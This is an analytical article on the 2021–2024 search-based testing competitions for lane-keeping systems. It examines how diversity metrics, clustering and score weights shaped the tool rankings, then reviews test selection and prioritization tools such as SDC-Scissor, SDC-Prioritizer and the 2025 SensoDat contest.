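In 2023, a tool's final score was the sum of its coverage for the two driving agents, DAVE-2 and BeamNG.AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that tools X and Y compete alone, and then a third tool joins and fills 15 new cells for DAVE-2 and none for BeamNG.AI. Each tool covers the same cells in every run.

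| Tool | BeamNG.AI | DAVE-2, before | Sum, before | DAVE-2, after | Sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 2 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Y | 8 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1.20 | 4 of 20 | 0.60 |

Y was ahead of X and is now behind, although neither tool's failures have changed. This can't happen on a single map, because all tools have the same denominator there.

More repetitions can also lower the score, because the numerator comes from one run and the denominator from all of them. If a tool is evaluated alone and each of its six runs fills ten cells that no other run fills, it scores 10/60, or 17%.

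Cell size can decide which tool wins. Suppose tool P finds failures at values 11, 13, 15 and 17 of some feature, and tool Q finds failures at 5, 25 and 35. With intervals of ten, P covers one cell and Q covers three. With intervals of one, P covers four and Q still covers three, so P wins.

Adding features has a similar effect. If two near-copies differ by a tenth of an interval on every feature and their positions relative to the cell borders are random, they land in different cells 19% of the time on a map with two features (1 − 0.9²) and 34% of the time on a map with four (1 − 0.9⁴).

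Biagiola and colleagues found that coverage in 2023 followed roughly the same pattern as the number of failures, and took this as a sign that the failures were quite diverse. Another possible explanation is that the map's cells were so small that many similar failures were counted separately. For BeamNG.AI, the two leading tools both had a relative coverage of about 0.002 per failure, so comparing them on the map added almost nothing to comparing their failure counts.

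### Clusters of failures

In 2024, Biagiola and Klikovits kept the feature map for half of the diversity score and based the other half on clusters. They pooled the failures of all tools and runs for each agent, described by the same four features, and processed them in three steps:

1. UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, reduces the four features to two coordinates.
2. K-means divides the points into K clusters by placing K centres so that the squared distances from the points to their nearest centres are small.
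3. The silhouette score selects K. For each point it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The organisers use the K with the best average.

They then calculated two numbers for each run of a tool:

coverage = clusters with at least one failure / K

entropy = −Σ pⱼ · log₂ pⱼ / log₂ K

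Here pⱼ is the share of the tool's failures in cluster j. Entropy is 1 if the failures are spread evenly over all clusters and 0 if they are all in one. Biagiola and Tonella had already used both measures in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023).

The table applies them to five invented tools. The last two columns show the results if the silhouette score is highest for two clusters, so that the first two merge and the last two merge.

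| Tool | Failures in each of four clusters | Coverage, K = 4 | Entropy, K = 4 | Coverage, K = 2 | Entropy, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same coverage, but entropy shows that B mostly repeated one kind of failure. However, entropy can also fall when a tool finds more failures. If C finds another 36 failures in the first cluster, its results become the same as B's, and its entropy drops from 1 to 0.25.

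D and E are equal with four clusters but differ widely with two, so the result of the comparison can depend on the number of clusters, K. *DreamTest* therefore compares tools at several values of K. The silhouette score also requires at least two clusters, so this method can't show that all the failures are of one kind.

A tool's score can also depend on which other tools' failures are pooled with its own, even for a single agent, because adding or removing a tool can split or merge clusters. In 2024, OptAngle supplied about 65% of the failures of BeamNG.AI, so it strongly influenced where the cluster centres lay.

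Biagiola and Klikovits used UMAP to get better clustering scores, even though there were only four features to reduce. Clear groups in UMAP's output don't prove that the failures form clear groups in the original features.

### The 60 metres around a departure

All four competitions compared only the part of the road near the failure, from 30 metres before the car left its lane to 30 metres after. Panichella and colleagues included the road before the departure to capture the car's recent steering and acceleration, and the road after it to capture the path the agent had planned. They kept the segments short to make them easy to compare.

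Without this cut, a generator could keep the hairpin that caused a failure, change the rest of the road, and get credit for a new failure each time. But the cut can also remove the cause of the failure, because BeamNG.AI may have made its mistake before the segment begins. At 70 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about 1.5 seconds. Slowing to 43 km/h, roughly the highest speed for a bend with a radius of 14.3 metres, takes about 39 metres at a moderate deceleration of 3 m/s².

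The same bend can follow a long straight on one road and a series of curves on another. The car may enter the bend too fast on the first road and off-centre on the second. If the last 30 metres before each departure look alike, the two failures have the same road features, and only the behavioural features can distinguish them.

The second half of the segment is also less relevant to DAVE-2, which doesn't plan a path. Agents take different amounts of time to drive a fixed length, and DAVE-2 needs at least 4.3 seconds to cover 30 metres at its limit of 25 km/h.

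### Do varied roads produce varied driving?

In a 2022 registered report, a study plan published before the analysis, Klikovits and colleagues proposed comparing 47 diversity measures and also testing whether varied roads lead to varied driving. Forty-five of the measures pair one of nine distances between roads with one of five ways of aggregating the distances, and the other two need no distances. The roads came from random generation and three tools in the 2022 competition, and the driving agents were BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2.

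The team planned to draw 100 random sets of roads at each of four sizes (10, 20, 50 and 100 roads). For each drive, they would compute the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of speed, acceleration, braking, steering and lateral position. The distances between drives on these 20 numbers would measure how much the driving varies within a set.

Klikovits and colleagues published the results in June 2026, with 53 measures instead of 47. They found a strong correlation between the diversity of roads and the diversity of driving. The feature map did best, with a correlation of 0.95, and took very little time to compute. The most effective ways of aggregating distances were the sum of all distances and distance entropy, which measures how evenly distances are distributed in a network linking the roads.

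This is good evidence for using road shape to choose a varied set of tests before running them, but weaker evidence for using it to count failures. The planned sets were random samples of all drives, including successful ones, while a competition has to distinguish among failures that may all be on sharp bends. Larger sets also tend to cover more cells and contain more varied driving, so a correlation across sets of different sizes would partly reflect size.

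The sum of distances also has a weakness for comparing tools, because duplicates can increase it, contrary to the registered report's description. Two roads 10 units apart have a sum of 10, and adding a copy of one of them raises it to 20. A generator could therefore raise its score by repeating roads. The feature map doesn't have this problem, because an exact copy with the same driving behaviour falls in a cell that is already filled.

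### Different roads, behaviours or faults

Two failures can be distinct because the roads differ, the car behaves differently, or different faults cause them. These definitions can give different counts. If a steering network turns too weakly in every right-hand bend, it may fail on 50 different roads because of one fault. If it drifts out of one bend and weaves out of another, the same gap in its training data may cause both behaviours. The competition features mix road shape with behaviour and don't identify faults.

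*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that lane-keeping systems in production cars often drift towards the outside of a bend, and that the drift grows in proportion to the curvature. This one behaviour could cause departures on many sharp bends, which a feature map would count as separate failures. The study also found that faded lane markings and low contrast between the lines and the road surface were major factors in failures, so two departures on identical bends may have different causes.

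In a conventional program, a fault is a mistake in the code that a developer can correct. A neural network has no equivalent line of code to correct, but a developer can check whether the same retraining fixes several failures. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, did this for image classifiers. They clustered misclassified images by visual features, correct class and predicted class, and treated each cluster as one fault. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters.

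| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer ConvNet | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

Retraining helped the chosen cluster much more than the others, so the clusters are somewhat related to what a developer can fix. They are not fully separate faults, though, since the retrained network also corrected its errors on more than a quarter of the images in other clusters. Some of that improvement may be chance, because two training runs rarely produce the same errors, and the experiment had no control that retrained the network without the extra images.

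The competition organisers did not check their clusters this way. A tester could do so for DAVE-2 by adding examples of correct driving on most of the roads in one cluster to the training data, retraining the network and testing it on the cluster's remaining roads. If the retraining also fixed the failures in another cluster, it would be hard to justify counting the two clusters as separate faults.

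Recent work makes clusters easier to interpret, though they often describe behaviour rather than causes. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ali, Stocco and colleagues, 2026) groups road sections by shape and driving behaviour, and removes roads that lead to equivalent driving. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests cars in traffic, first removes near-duplicate failures and then groups the rest into named modes. In one mode, the tested car changes lane into a vehicle beside it. That label is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the other vehicle or misjudged the gap.

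*CorrectAD* (2025) groups failures by cause instead. Experts describe why a planning model's path led to a collision, a language model extracts keywords from their descriptions, and a clustering algorithm groups the keywords into classes of causes. These classes are closer to what a developer needs, but they depend on the experts identifying the causes correctly.

Li and colleagues classify failures by the results of neighbouring tests. They call a failure "irrational" if it occurs outside the most critical tests, and "overall" if the autopilot fails a traffic pattern at every level of difficulty. For example, three of their eight autopilots failed to move in lane-change tests. On generated roads, this classification would distinguish an agent that fails only on the sharpest bends from one that also fails on an isolated moderate bend.

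The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and repeat the drive. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes an existing tool, ROCAS, that narrows down causes by rerunning a failed scenario with altered software and physical parameters. For lane keeping, a tester could lower the speed limit, increase the tyre grip or lengthen the approach to the bend, then group failures by which change keeps the car in its lane. Testing three changes on each of 40 failing roads, at 34 seconds per drive, would take about 68 minutes of simulated driving.

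## The tool competitions of 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, research groups entered their test generators in a yearly competition to find failures of lane-keeping systems. All the tools in one edition had the same budgets and failure criteria, which often differ between studies of individual tools. The rankings still depended heavily on how the organisers scored the results.

The competition was part of the Search-Based Software Testing (SBST) workshop, which changed its name to Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) for the 2023 edition (Guizzo and Panichella, 2023). "SBST 2022" and "SBFT 2023" are therefore consecutive editions of one event. According to JKU's *SBFT CPS Tool Competition 2024* (2024), a page from Johannes Kepler University Linz, the name changed because research on fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, had come to address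 problems similar to those in search-based testing.

### The shared task

The organisers supplied an open-source framework that ran each tool as a plug-in. When a tool submitted a valid road, the framework tested the driving agent on it in BeamNG.tech and returned the result, which the tool could use to propose its next road. This continued until the time ran out. Competitors could practise with the simulator and the agents, but from 2022 the organisers did not disclose the final settings.

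| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Deeper, Frenetic, GABExploit, GABExplore, Swat | AdaFrenetic, AmbieGen, EvoMBT, FreneticV, GenRL, WOGAN | CRAG, EvoMBT, RIGAA, RoadSign, Spirale, WOGAN | AmbieGenVAE, CRAG, OptAngle |
| Agents | BeamNG.AI | BeamNG.AI, DAVE-2 | BeamNG.AI, DAVE-2 | BeamNG.AI, DAVE-2 |
| Speed limit | none (long runs), 70 km/h (short runs) | 70 km/h, 35 km/h | 70 km/h, 25 km/h | 70 km/h, 25 km/h |
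| Time per run | 5 h, 2 h | 1 h to generate roads, 2 h of simulated driving | 3 h | 3 h |
| OOB tolerance | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.1 |
| Runs per tool | 5, 10 | 10 per agent | 6, 5 | 6 per agent |
| Metric | failures, sparseness and valid roads, reported separately | 60% map coverage, 20% speed of generation, 20% validity | coverage of a four-feature map | 50% map coverage, 25% cluster coverage, 25% entropy |
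| Winner | none named | AmbieGen | CRAG | CRAG |

GABExploit and GABExplore are two versions of GA-Bézier. AdaFrenetic and FreneticV extend Frenetic, and GenRL uses reinforcement learning. RoadSign starts from a varied set of roads and optimises road features that may cause failures. Spirale is also search-based.

In 2021, Frenetic and GABExploit found at least ten times as many failures as any other tool, according to Panichella and colleagues. Frenetic's results were consistent across runs, and its failures had the highest sparseness in both set-ups. GABExploit found more than 120 failures in some runs and none in others, so its average is a poor guide to the result of a single run. Frenetic would probably have won under most scoring rules, although it produced the most invalid roads.

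Swat was the closest tool to a random baseline in that edition, because it joined random road segments without evolutionary search. It averaged fewer than two failures in a two-hour run. Deeper and GABExplore also averaged fewer than two, although they did use a search.

### 2022: points for speed and validity

Gambi and colleagues introduced a combined score:

score = 0.6 · diversity + 0.2 · speed + 0.2 · validity

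Diversity is the share of feature-map cells covered, and validity is the share of valid roads. Speed is the number of roads generated per unit of generation time, rescaled so that the slowest run of any tool gets 0 and the fastest gets 1. The table shows each tool's weighted points, summed over the two agents.

| Tool | Diversity | Speed | Validity | Total | Place by total | Place by diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
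| AmbieGen | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.386 | 0.877 | 1 | 1 |
| WOGAN | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.176 | 0.776 | 2 | 3 |
| FreneticV | 0.347 | 0.002 | 0.400 | 0.749 | 3 | 2 |
| GenRL | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 4 | 5 |
| EvoMBT | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 5 | 6 |
| AdaFrenetic | 0.154 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.227 | 6 | 4 |

If the tools were ranked on diversity alone, AmbieGen would still win, but FreneticV would pass WOGAN, and AdaFrenetic would move from last place to fourth. WOGAN and FreneticV would have tied if the organisers had averaged each tool's places for the two agents, since each came second for one agent and third for the other.

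WOGAN placed second because it generated roads quickly. It took about 0.04 seconds per road for BeamNG.AI, while AmbieGen took 6.7 seconds, so every other tool scored almost zero on the rescaled measure. The time WOGAN saved had little practical value, because generation and driving had separate time limits and only AdaFrenetic used up its hour for generating roads.

Validity points were even easier to earn. EvoMBT scored 0.200 on DAVE-2 with no diversity credit, because all of its roughly 22 roads per run were valid. AdaFrenetic found more varied failures but scored 0.044. A tool that submitted only straight roads, as fast as possible, could have earned up to 0.800 across both agents without causing any failures. It would have finished second, because its speed would also have taken away most of WOGAN's speed points.

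Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, do not consider the validity score particularly important, pointing out that a tool could run the organisers' road checker itself and submit only the roads that pass. If WOGAN had done so, it would have gained 0.224 points and won the competition with exactly the same failures, finishing at about 1.000, well ahead of AmbieGen. This assumes that its speed points stayed about the same, which is likely, because WOGAN's own fastest run set the top of that scale.

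The time budget also favoured short roads. WOGAN's roads were only about 75 metres long, and the organisers measured driving in simulated seconds, which exclude scene loading. WOGAN could therefore test 1,146 valid roads on BeamNG.AI in two hours, at about six seconds each, while AmbieGen tested 495. Peltomäki and colleagues report an average of 330.3 failures for WOGAN and 90.4 for AmbieGen. The failure rates per valid road were much closer, at 29% and 18%.

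### 2023: a diversity score that counted failures

In 2023, Biagiola and colleagues dropped the points for speed and validity and ranked the tools only by their coverage of a four-feature map. In the final ranking in their report, the columns for the two agents appear to be swapped. The report gives WOGAN 22.8 failures per run on BeamNG.AI and 0.4 on DAVE-2, but the ranking lists its coverage as 0.006 for BeamNG.AI and 0.064 for DAVE-2. The report's box plots also show higher coverage for BeamNG.AI. The table below reverses the columns, which doesn't affect the sums.

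| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Coverage, BeamNG.AI | Failures, DAVE-2 | Coverage, DAVE-2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 0.138 | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 0.091 | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 0.006 | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

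The correction reverses the report's explanation of WOGAN's third place. Biagiola and colleagues attribute it mainly to good results on DAVE-2, but WOGAN found only two failures of DAVE-2 in five runs, and its third place came from its results on BeamNG.AI.

With the columns corrected, every tool's coverage on DAVE-2 is close to its number of failures divided by 71. The six tools found 73 DAVE-2 failures across all runs, so almost every failure must have fallen in its own cell. Coverage per failure was also nearly constant for BeamNG.AI, at about 0.003 for most tools (the printed columns would give about 0.002 for the two leaders). For each agent, the diversity score therefore ranked the tools exactly as a count of failures would have.

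Adding the two relative coverages also weighted the agents unequally, because the tools together filled far fewer cells for DAVE-2 than for BeamNG.AI. One failure of DAVE-2 therefore counted about as much as four or five failures of BeamNG.AI.

CRAG came first and RIGAA second on both agents, so their places don't depend on how the scores are combined. WOGAN came third and fifth on the two agents, EvoMBT fourth on both, and RoadSign fifth and third. These three have the same average place, so their order depends on the method used to combine the scores.

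### 2024: 167 failures and last place

In 2024, OptAngle found far more failures of BeamNG.AI than its rivals did, but it came last. Biagiola and Klikovits scored diversity separately for each of the two agents and averaged the scores.

| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Failures, DAVE-2 | Diversity, BeamNG.AI | Diversity, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 16.8 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
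| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

BeamNG.AI failed on 46% of OptAngle's valid roads, compared with about 14% of CRAG's. But OptAngle's failures covered only 5% of the filled map cells per run, against 11% for CRAG and 13% for AmbieGenVAE. In this case the map did distinguish many failures from varied ones. OptAngle's last place is reasonable if the aim is to find different kinds of failure, though it would have been the best choice for someone who only wanted many failing roads.

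The official weights did not match how much each measure contributed to the scores. Map coverage had half the weight but contributed only 13 to 16% of each tool's final score, because its values never exceeded 0.14. Entropy had a quarter of the weight but contributed about half of the score or more.

| Share of final score from | CRAG | AmbieGenVAE | OptAngle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map coverage (weight 50%) | 15% | 16% | 13% |
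| Cluster coverage (weight 25%) | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| Entropy (weight 25%) | 48% | 53% | 60% |

The weights did not affect the order in 2024. CRAG had the best average across the two agents on all three measures, and AmbieGenVAE had the second best. In a closer contest, differences in entropy could have determined the result even though map coverage had twice the weight.

CRAG won because of its results on DAVE-2, where it was far ahead on all three measures. AmbieGenVAE was slightly ahead on all three for BeamNG.AI. The clustering of failures increased CRAG's lead on DAVE-2. Biagiola and Klikovits do not give the number of clusters, but the published averages limit what it could be. AmbieGenVAE found 2.3 failures of DAVE-2 per run and covered 35% of the clusters, so there can't have been more than six. For BeamNG.AI, the tools had fairly high entropy but low coverage, which is only possible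 with at least 75 clusters. CRAG could therefore cover nearly every DAVE-2 cluster with about 17 failures, while no tool could come close to that on BeamNG.AI with about 45 failures.

DAVE-2 therefore had more influence on the final average than BeamNG.AI. But CRAG would still have finished well ahead if the best tool for each agent had received a score of 1 and the others proportionally less. Only a ranking by average place, which ignores the size of a lead, would have produced a tie between CRAG and AmbieGenVAE.

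### Why the tools found fewer failures of DAVE-2

Every tool with published failure counts for both agents, except RoadSign in 2023, found fewer failures of DAVE-2 than of BeamNG.AI. This is partly because DAVE-2 drives more slowly, so fewer tests fit into the same time. In 2023, CRAG completed about 266 valid drives per run with BeamNG.AI and 129 with DAVE-2, which explains a factor of about two in the sevenfold drop in its failures, from 43.3 to 6.0. The share of valid roads that caused a failure also fell, from 16% to 5%.

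Lower speed also makes each bend easier to take, and the stricter OOB tolerance for DAVE-2 clearly did not make up for that.

Peltomäki and colleagues suggest another reason for WOGAN's poor result in 2022, when it found 3.1 failures of DAVE-2 per run and AmbieGen found 15.3. On random roads, DAVE-2 often kept nearly the whole car inside its lane, so WOGAN's networks learned from almost identical fitness scores. They think the lane margin would have worked better as a fitness measure. They had also tuned WOGAN mainly on BeamNG.AI.

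This explanation fits AmbieGen's lead, since AmbieGen's search needs no feedback from the simulator. It may also apply to OptAngle, which uses failures during testing as one of its objectives and found 167.2 failures of BeamNG.AI but only 3.0 of DAVE-2. Neither case shows that this is the cause, because the tools differ in many other ways.

In 2023, RoadSign found an average of 1.8 failures per run when testing BeamNG.AI and 2.4 when testing DAVE-2, although it completed less than half as many drives with DAVE-2. Each average is based on only about a dozen failures, so the difference may be due to chance.

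### How much the rankings show

Each tool had only five to ten runs per setting, enough to establish the large differences but not the small ones. In 2022, AmbieGen averaged 15.3 failures of DAVE-2 with a standard deviation of 6.3, and FreneticV averaged 11.1 with a standard deviation of 4.5. With ten runs each, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. WOGAN's lead over AmbieGen on BeamNG.AI, 330.3 to 90.4, is far too large to be due to chance. The organisers of the 2021 and 2022 competitions published significance tests for a parallel contest on Java programs but not for the road generators.

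None of the four reports includes results for a purely random generator, so their tables can show that one tool beat another, but not that its search was better than choosing roads at random. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* compares WOGAN with random generation on a benchmark derived from the 2023 competition, with 20 repetitions. The paper scores each road from 0 (a failure) to 1 (no difficulty). With five curvatures per road, the hardest quarter of random roads scored 0.65 or less, while the hardest quarter from WOGAN's trained generator scored 0.30 or less.

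WOGAN's roads were thus clearly harder, but slightly less varied. A sample of 300 roads formed about 39 groups of similar roads, compared with 50 for random roads. Unlike random generation, WOGAN also used 300 drives for training before it produced this sample. According to the paper, these results are not comparable with those of the competition, because the budget and the diversity measure were different.

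Failure counts from different years aren't comparable either, even where the settings look the same. BeamNG.AI had the same speed limit and tolerance in 2022 and 2023, but WOGAN's failures fell from 330.3 to 22.8 per run. The 2023 budget was in real time, so it included the time spent loading scenes, and WOGAN could test only about a third as many valid roads. The share of these that caused a failure also fell, from 29% to 6%, possibly because the simulator version and the tool had both changed.

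The 2024 organisers reused the 2023 set-up, including the simulator version, and CRAG took part in both years. It found about as many failures of BeamNG.AI in 2024 as in 2023 (41.2 and 43.3), but the failures it found in DAVE-2 rose from 6.0 to 16.8. The team may have improved the tool, but the organisers also ran the DAVE-2 tests on a different computer, and CRAG generated about 50% more roads in the same three hours. With a real-time budget, the computer's speed affects how many failures a tool can find. This is fair to the tools within one edition, because they all use the same machine for a given agent, but it makes the counts hard to reproduce on other machines.

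Two research groups did well repeatedly. Humeniuk, Khomh and colleagues built AmbieGen, RIGAA and AmbieGenVAE, which finished first, second and second. Arcaini and Cetinkaya were on the Frenetic team in 2021 and later won twice with CRAG. These tools search quite differently, so the results may reflect the groups' experience with the task as much as any particular algorithm.

Some tool developers also helped organise the competition. Klikovits, another member of the Frenetic team, helped organise the editions that CRAG won, and Peltomäki, one of WOGAN's developers, helped organise the 2023 edition, which WOGAN entered. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. The organisers applied the same formula to every tool, and the reports give no sign of favouritism.

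The rankings are most convincing when a tool leads under several scoring rules, as AmbieGen did in 2022 and CRAG did in 2023. Even these results apply only to flat roads on a small map, tested in one simulator with two agents. The same tool could rank very differently with another agent, as OptAngle's and WOGAN's results on DAVE-2 suggest.

### The end of the road-generation contest

Three tools entered in 2024, half as many as the year before. Biagiola and Klikovits attribute the drop to a new contest on testing drones. WOGAN's developers did move to the drone contest, where their tool came first.

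The 2025 and 2026 editions had no road-generation contest for cars. In 2025, SBFT's *Tool Competitions* listed a car contest on selecting tests from an existing set, and in 2026 SBFT listed one on putting existing tests in the best order. Contests on generating new tests continued only for drones.

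## Choosing which roads to simulate

In regression testing, developers rerun a set of tests, called a test suite, after changing the software. Choosing among existing roads, as the car contests have required since 2025, is useful for this. At about a minute per drive, a suite of 30,000 roads would take one simulator three weeks.

Selection saves time by running only the roads on which the lane-keeping system seems likely to fail, but it misses any failures on the roads it skips. Prioritization keeps every road and runs the most promising ones first, so a tester who stops early has already seen many of the failures. A poor ordering only delays finding a failure. Most of these tools use only the road's geometry, which the tester knows before the simulation. AmbieGen's car model and WOGAN's analyser make similar predictions during road generation.

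### SDC-Scissor

Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, present SDC-Scissor. The tool trains a classifier on roads with known outcomes, then skips new roads that the classifier expects the car to pass. It describes each road by 16 numbers:

- the road's length and the straight-line distance from start to finish
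- the number of left turns, right turns and straights, and the total angle turned
- the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the turn angles, and the same five values for the turn radii

The team generated about 8,500 random roads with AsFault and recorded 14,100 drives. One driving agent, BeamNG.AI, used three settings, from cautious to reckless. The other, Driver.AI, is a planner that comes with AsFault and also knows the road in advance. It calculates the highest safe speed for each bend as √(μ·g·r), where μ is the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the bend's radius.

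Logistic regression gave the most consistent results of the four standard models tested. It adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability of failure. The table shows its results on roads outside its training data.

| Agent | Drives that failed | Correct predictions | Correct if always guessing the commoner outcome | Share of predicted failures that failed | Share of failures predicted |
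|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 26% | 66% | 74% | 43% | 87% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 45% | 71% | 55% | 78% | 65% |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 96% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% | 83% |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 56% | 81% | 23% | 57% |

The paper's best accuracy, 93.4%, comes from another model on the reckless setting, where always predicting failure would have been 96% accurate. Comparing the failure rate among drives predicted to fail with the rate among all drives is more useful. Selection raises the failure rate from 26% to 43% for the cautious setting, but only from 19% to 23% for Driver.AI, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

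Khatiri and colleagues also counted the drives needed to find ten failures with the moderate setting. When 5% of the available roads led to failures, SDC-Scissor needed about 99 drives and random choice needed 171. SDC-Scissor's drives took 84 minutes to simulate, compared with 141 for random choice. When 70% of the roads led to failures, SDC-Scissor needed 11 drives and random choice needed 14. Based on the paper's figures, the tool reduced the time spent on passing drives by 42 to 72%. The paper reports a reduction of 170%, which is impossible.

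In a third experiment, AsFault generated new roads for six hours and SDC-Scissor decided which ones to drive.

| Method | Drives | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 472 | 195 |
| Model trained on the existing dataset | 405 | 265 |
| Model trained on 60 drives, then updated | 378 | 256 |

The model that started with only 60 drives did almost as well as the one trained on thousands.

### Scoring an ordering

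The usual score for a prioritization is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests, of which m fail, it is:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (n · m) + 1/(2n)

Suppose a suite has six roads and the car fails on two of them.

| Positions of the two failures | APFD |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (best) | 1 − 3/12 + 1/12 = 0.83 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 − 4/12 + 1/12 = 0.75 |
| 2 and 5 | 1 − 7/12 + 1/12 = 0.50 |
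| 5 and 6 (worst) | 1 − 11/12 + 1/12 = 0.17 |

A random order scores 0.50 on average. The best possible score is 1 − m/(2n) for m failing tests out of n, so it falls as the share of failing tests rises. Scores from suites with different failure rates therefore aren't directly comparable. The road studies also count each failing road as a separate fault, even if it is nearly identical to another.

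APFD treats all tests as equally long. Elbaum and Malishevsky (2001), in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, introduced a version that accounts for differences in cost and in the severity of faults. If all faults are equally severe, it takes this form:

APFDc = Σ (cost of all tests from the failing one onwards − half the failing test's cost) / (m · total cost)

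The sum runs over the failing tests. Suppose the two failing drives in the six-road suite take 30 and 60 seconds, and the whole suite takes 200 seconds. Running the 30-second drive first and the 60-second drive next gives (185 + 140)/400 = 0.81. Swapping them gives (170 + 125)/400 = 0.74, although APFD is 0.83 for both orders.

### Ordering by variety and running time

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021), in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, developed SDC-Prioritizer, which orders roads without predicting failures. It uses the same 16 features as SDC-Scissor, condensed into ten to remove overlap. NSGA-II then evolves whole orderings towards two goals:

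variety = Σ distance(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) / i, to be as large as possible

cost = Σ cost(tᵢ) / i, to be as small as possible

Here tᵢ is the road in position i, and its cost is its running time in earlier drives. Dividing by i gives more weight to the start of the ordering. The variety goal compares each road only with the one before it, so an ordering that alternates between two kinds of bend can score well while leaving other kinds until the end.

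Averaged over three suites, the cost-aware score was about 0.82 for SDC-Prioritizer, about 0.80 for a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the road offering the most variety per second, and 0.50 for random orders. Computing an order took about 12 minutes, compared with 16 to 106 hours to run a suite. The table shows how many failures appeared in the first fifth of the running time.

| Suite | Failures in total | Random | Greedy | SDC-Prioritizer |
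|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 312 | 87 | 203 | 234 |
| Driver.AI | 1,045 | 225 | 760 | 845 |

The third suite used BeamNG.AI's moderate setting. Its published counts of failures found, 469 for SDC-Prioritizer and 154 for random order, can't be right for a suite with 2,543 failures, because a random order would find about 500 in that time.

SDC-Prioritizer found 81% of Driver.AI's failures in a fifth of the time, which is surprisingly good for a method that doesn't predict failure. On what appears to be the same set of drives, SDC-Scissor could barely predict from the same features which roads would fail. SDC-Prioritizer also uses past running times. If failing drives tend to end early, a short running time indicates a failure, and running the shortest tests first largely repeats the earlier failures. This makes sense after a small software change, but it doesn't help with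 roads that nobody has driven. Using estimates from road length instead would show how much of the gain comes from past running times.

### SensoDat and the 2025 contest

Research on road selection needs many roads with known outcomes. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) provides data from 32,580 drives in BeamNG.tech on roads generated by Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen. The drives are grouped into 36 collections, each from one generator. For each drive, the dataset includes the outcome, the car's path and readings over time from up to 81 simulated sensors. The car failed in 12,654 drives, or 39%. The team set the OOB tolerance to 0.5 to get a fairly even mix of passes and failures, so the failure rate depends on that choice. Some labels may also be unstable, because the outcome on the same road can differ between drives.

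The first selection contest used this dataset. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (ICST is a software testing conference), Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) gave each tool 80% of every collection for training and had it choose roads from the remaining 20%. The random baseline selected each road with a probability of one half. All figures below are averages per collection.

| Tool | Roads selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure | Share of all failures selected (estimate) |
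|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s | 78% |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 73 s | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s | 55% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s | 35% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s | 45% |
| Random | 88 | 38% | 156 s | 48% |

The organisers did not report recall, the share of all failures that a tool selected. The last column gives an estimate based on SensoDat's totals, which imply about 70 failures in the average test set. ITS4SDC selected 68 roads, which included about 55 of those failures.

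Comparing the tools requires recall (the share of failing roads that a tool selects) as well as failure rate, because a tool could get a perfect failure rate by selecting a single road that is certain to fail. The DRVN Tool's selections failed nearly as often as ITS4SDC's, but it probably missed about 85% of the failures. ITS4SDC did well on both measures, so its lead is convincing.

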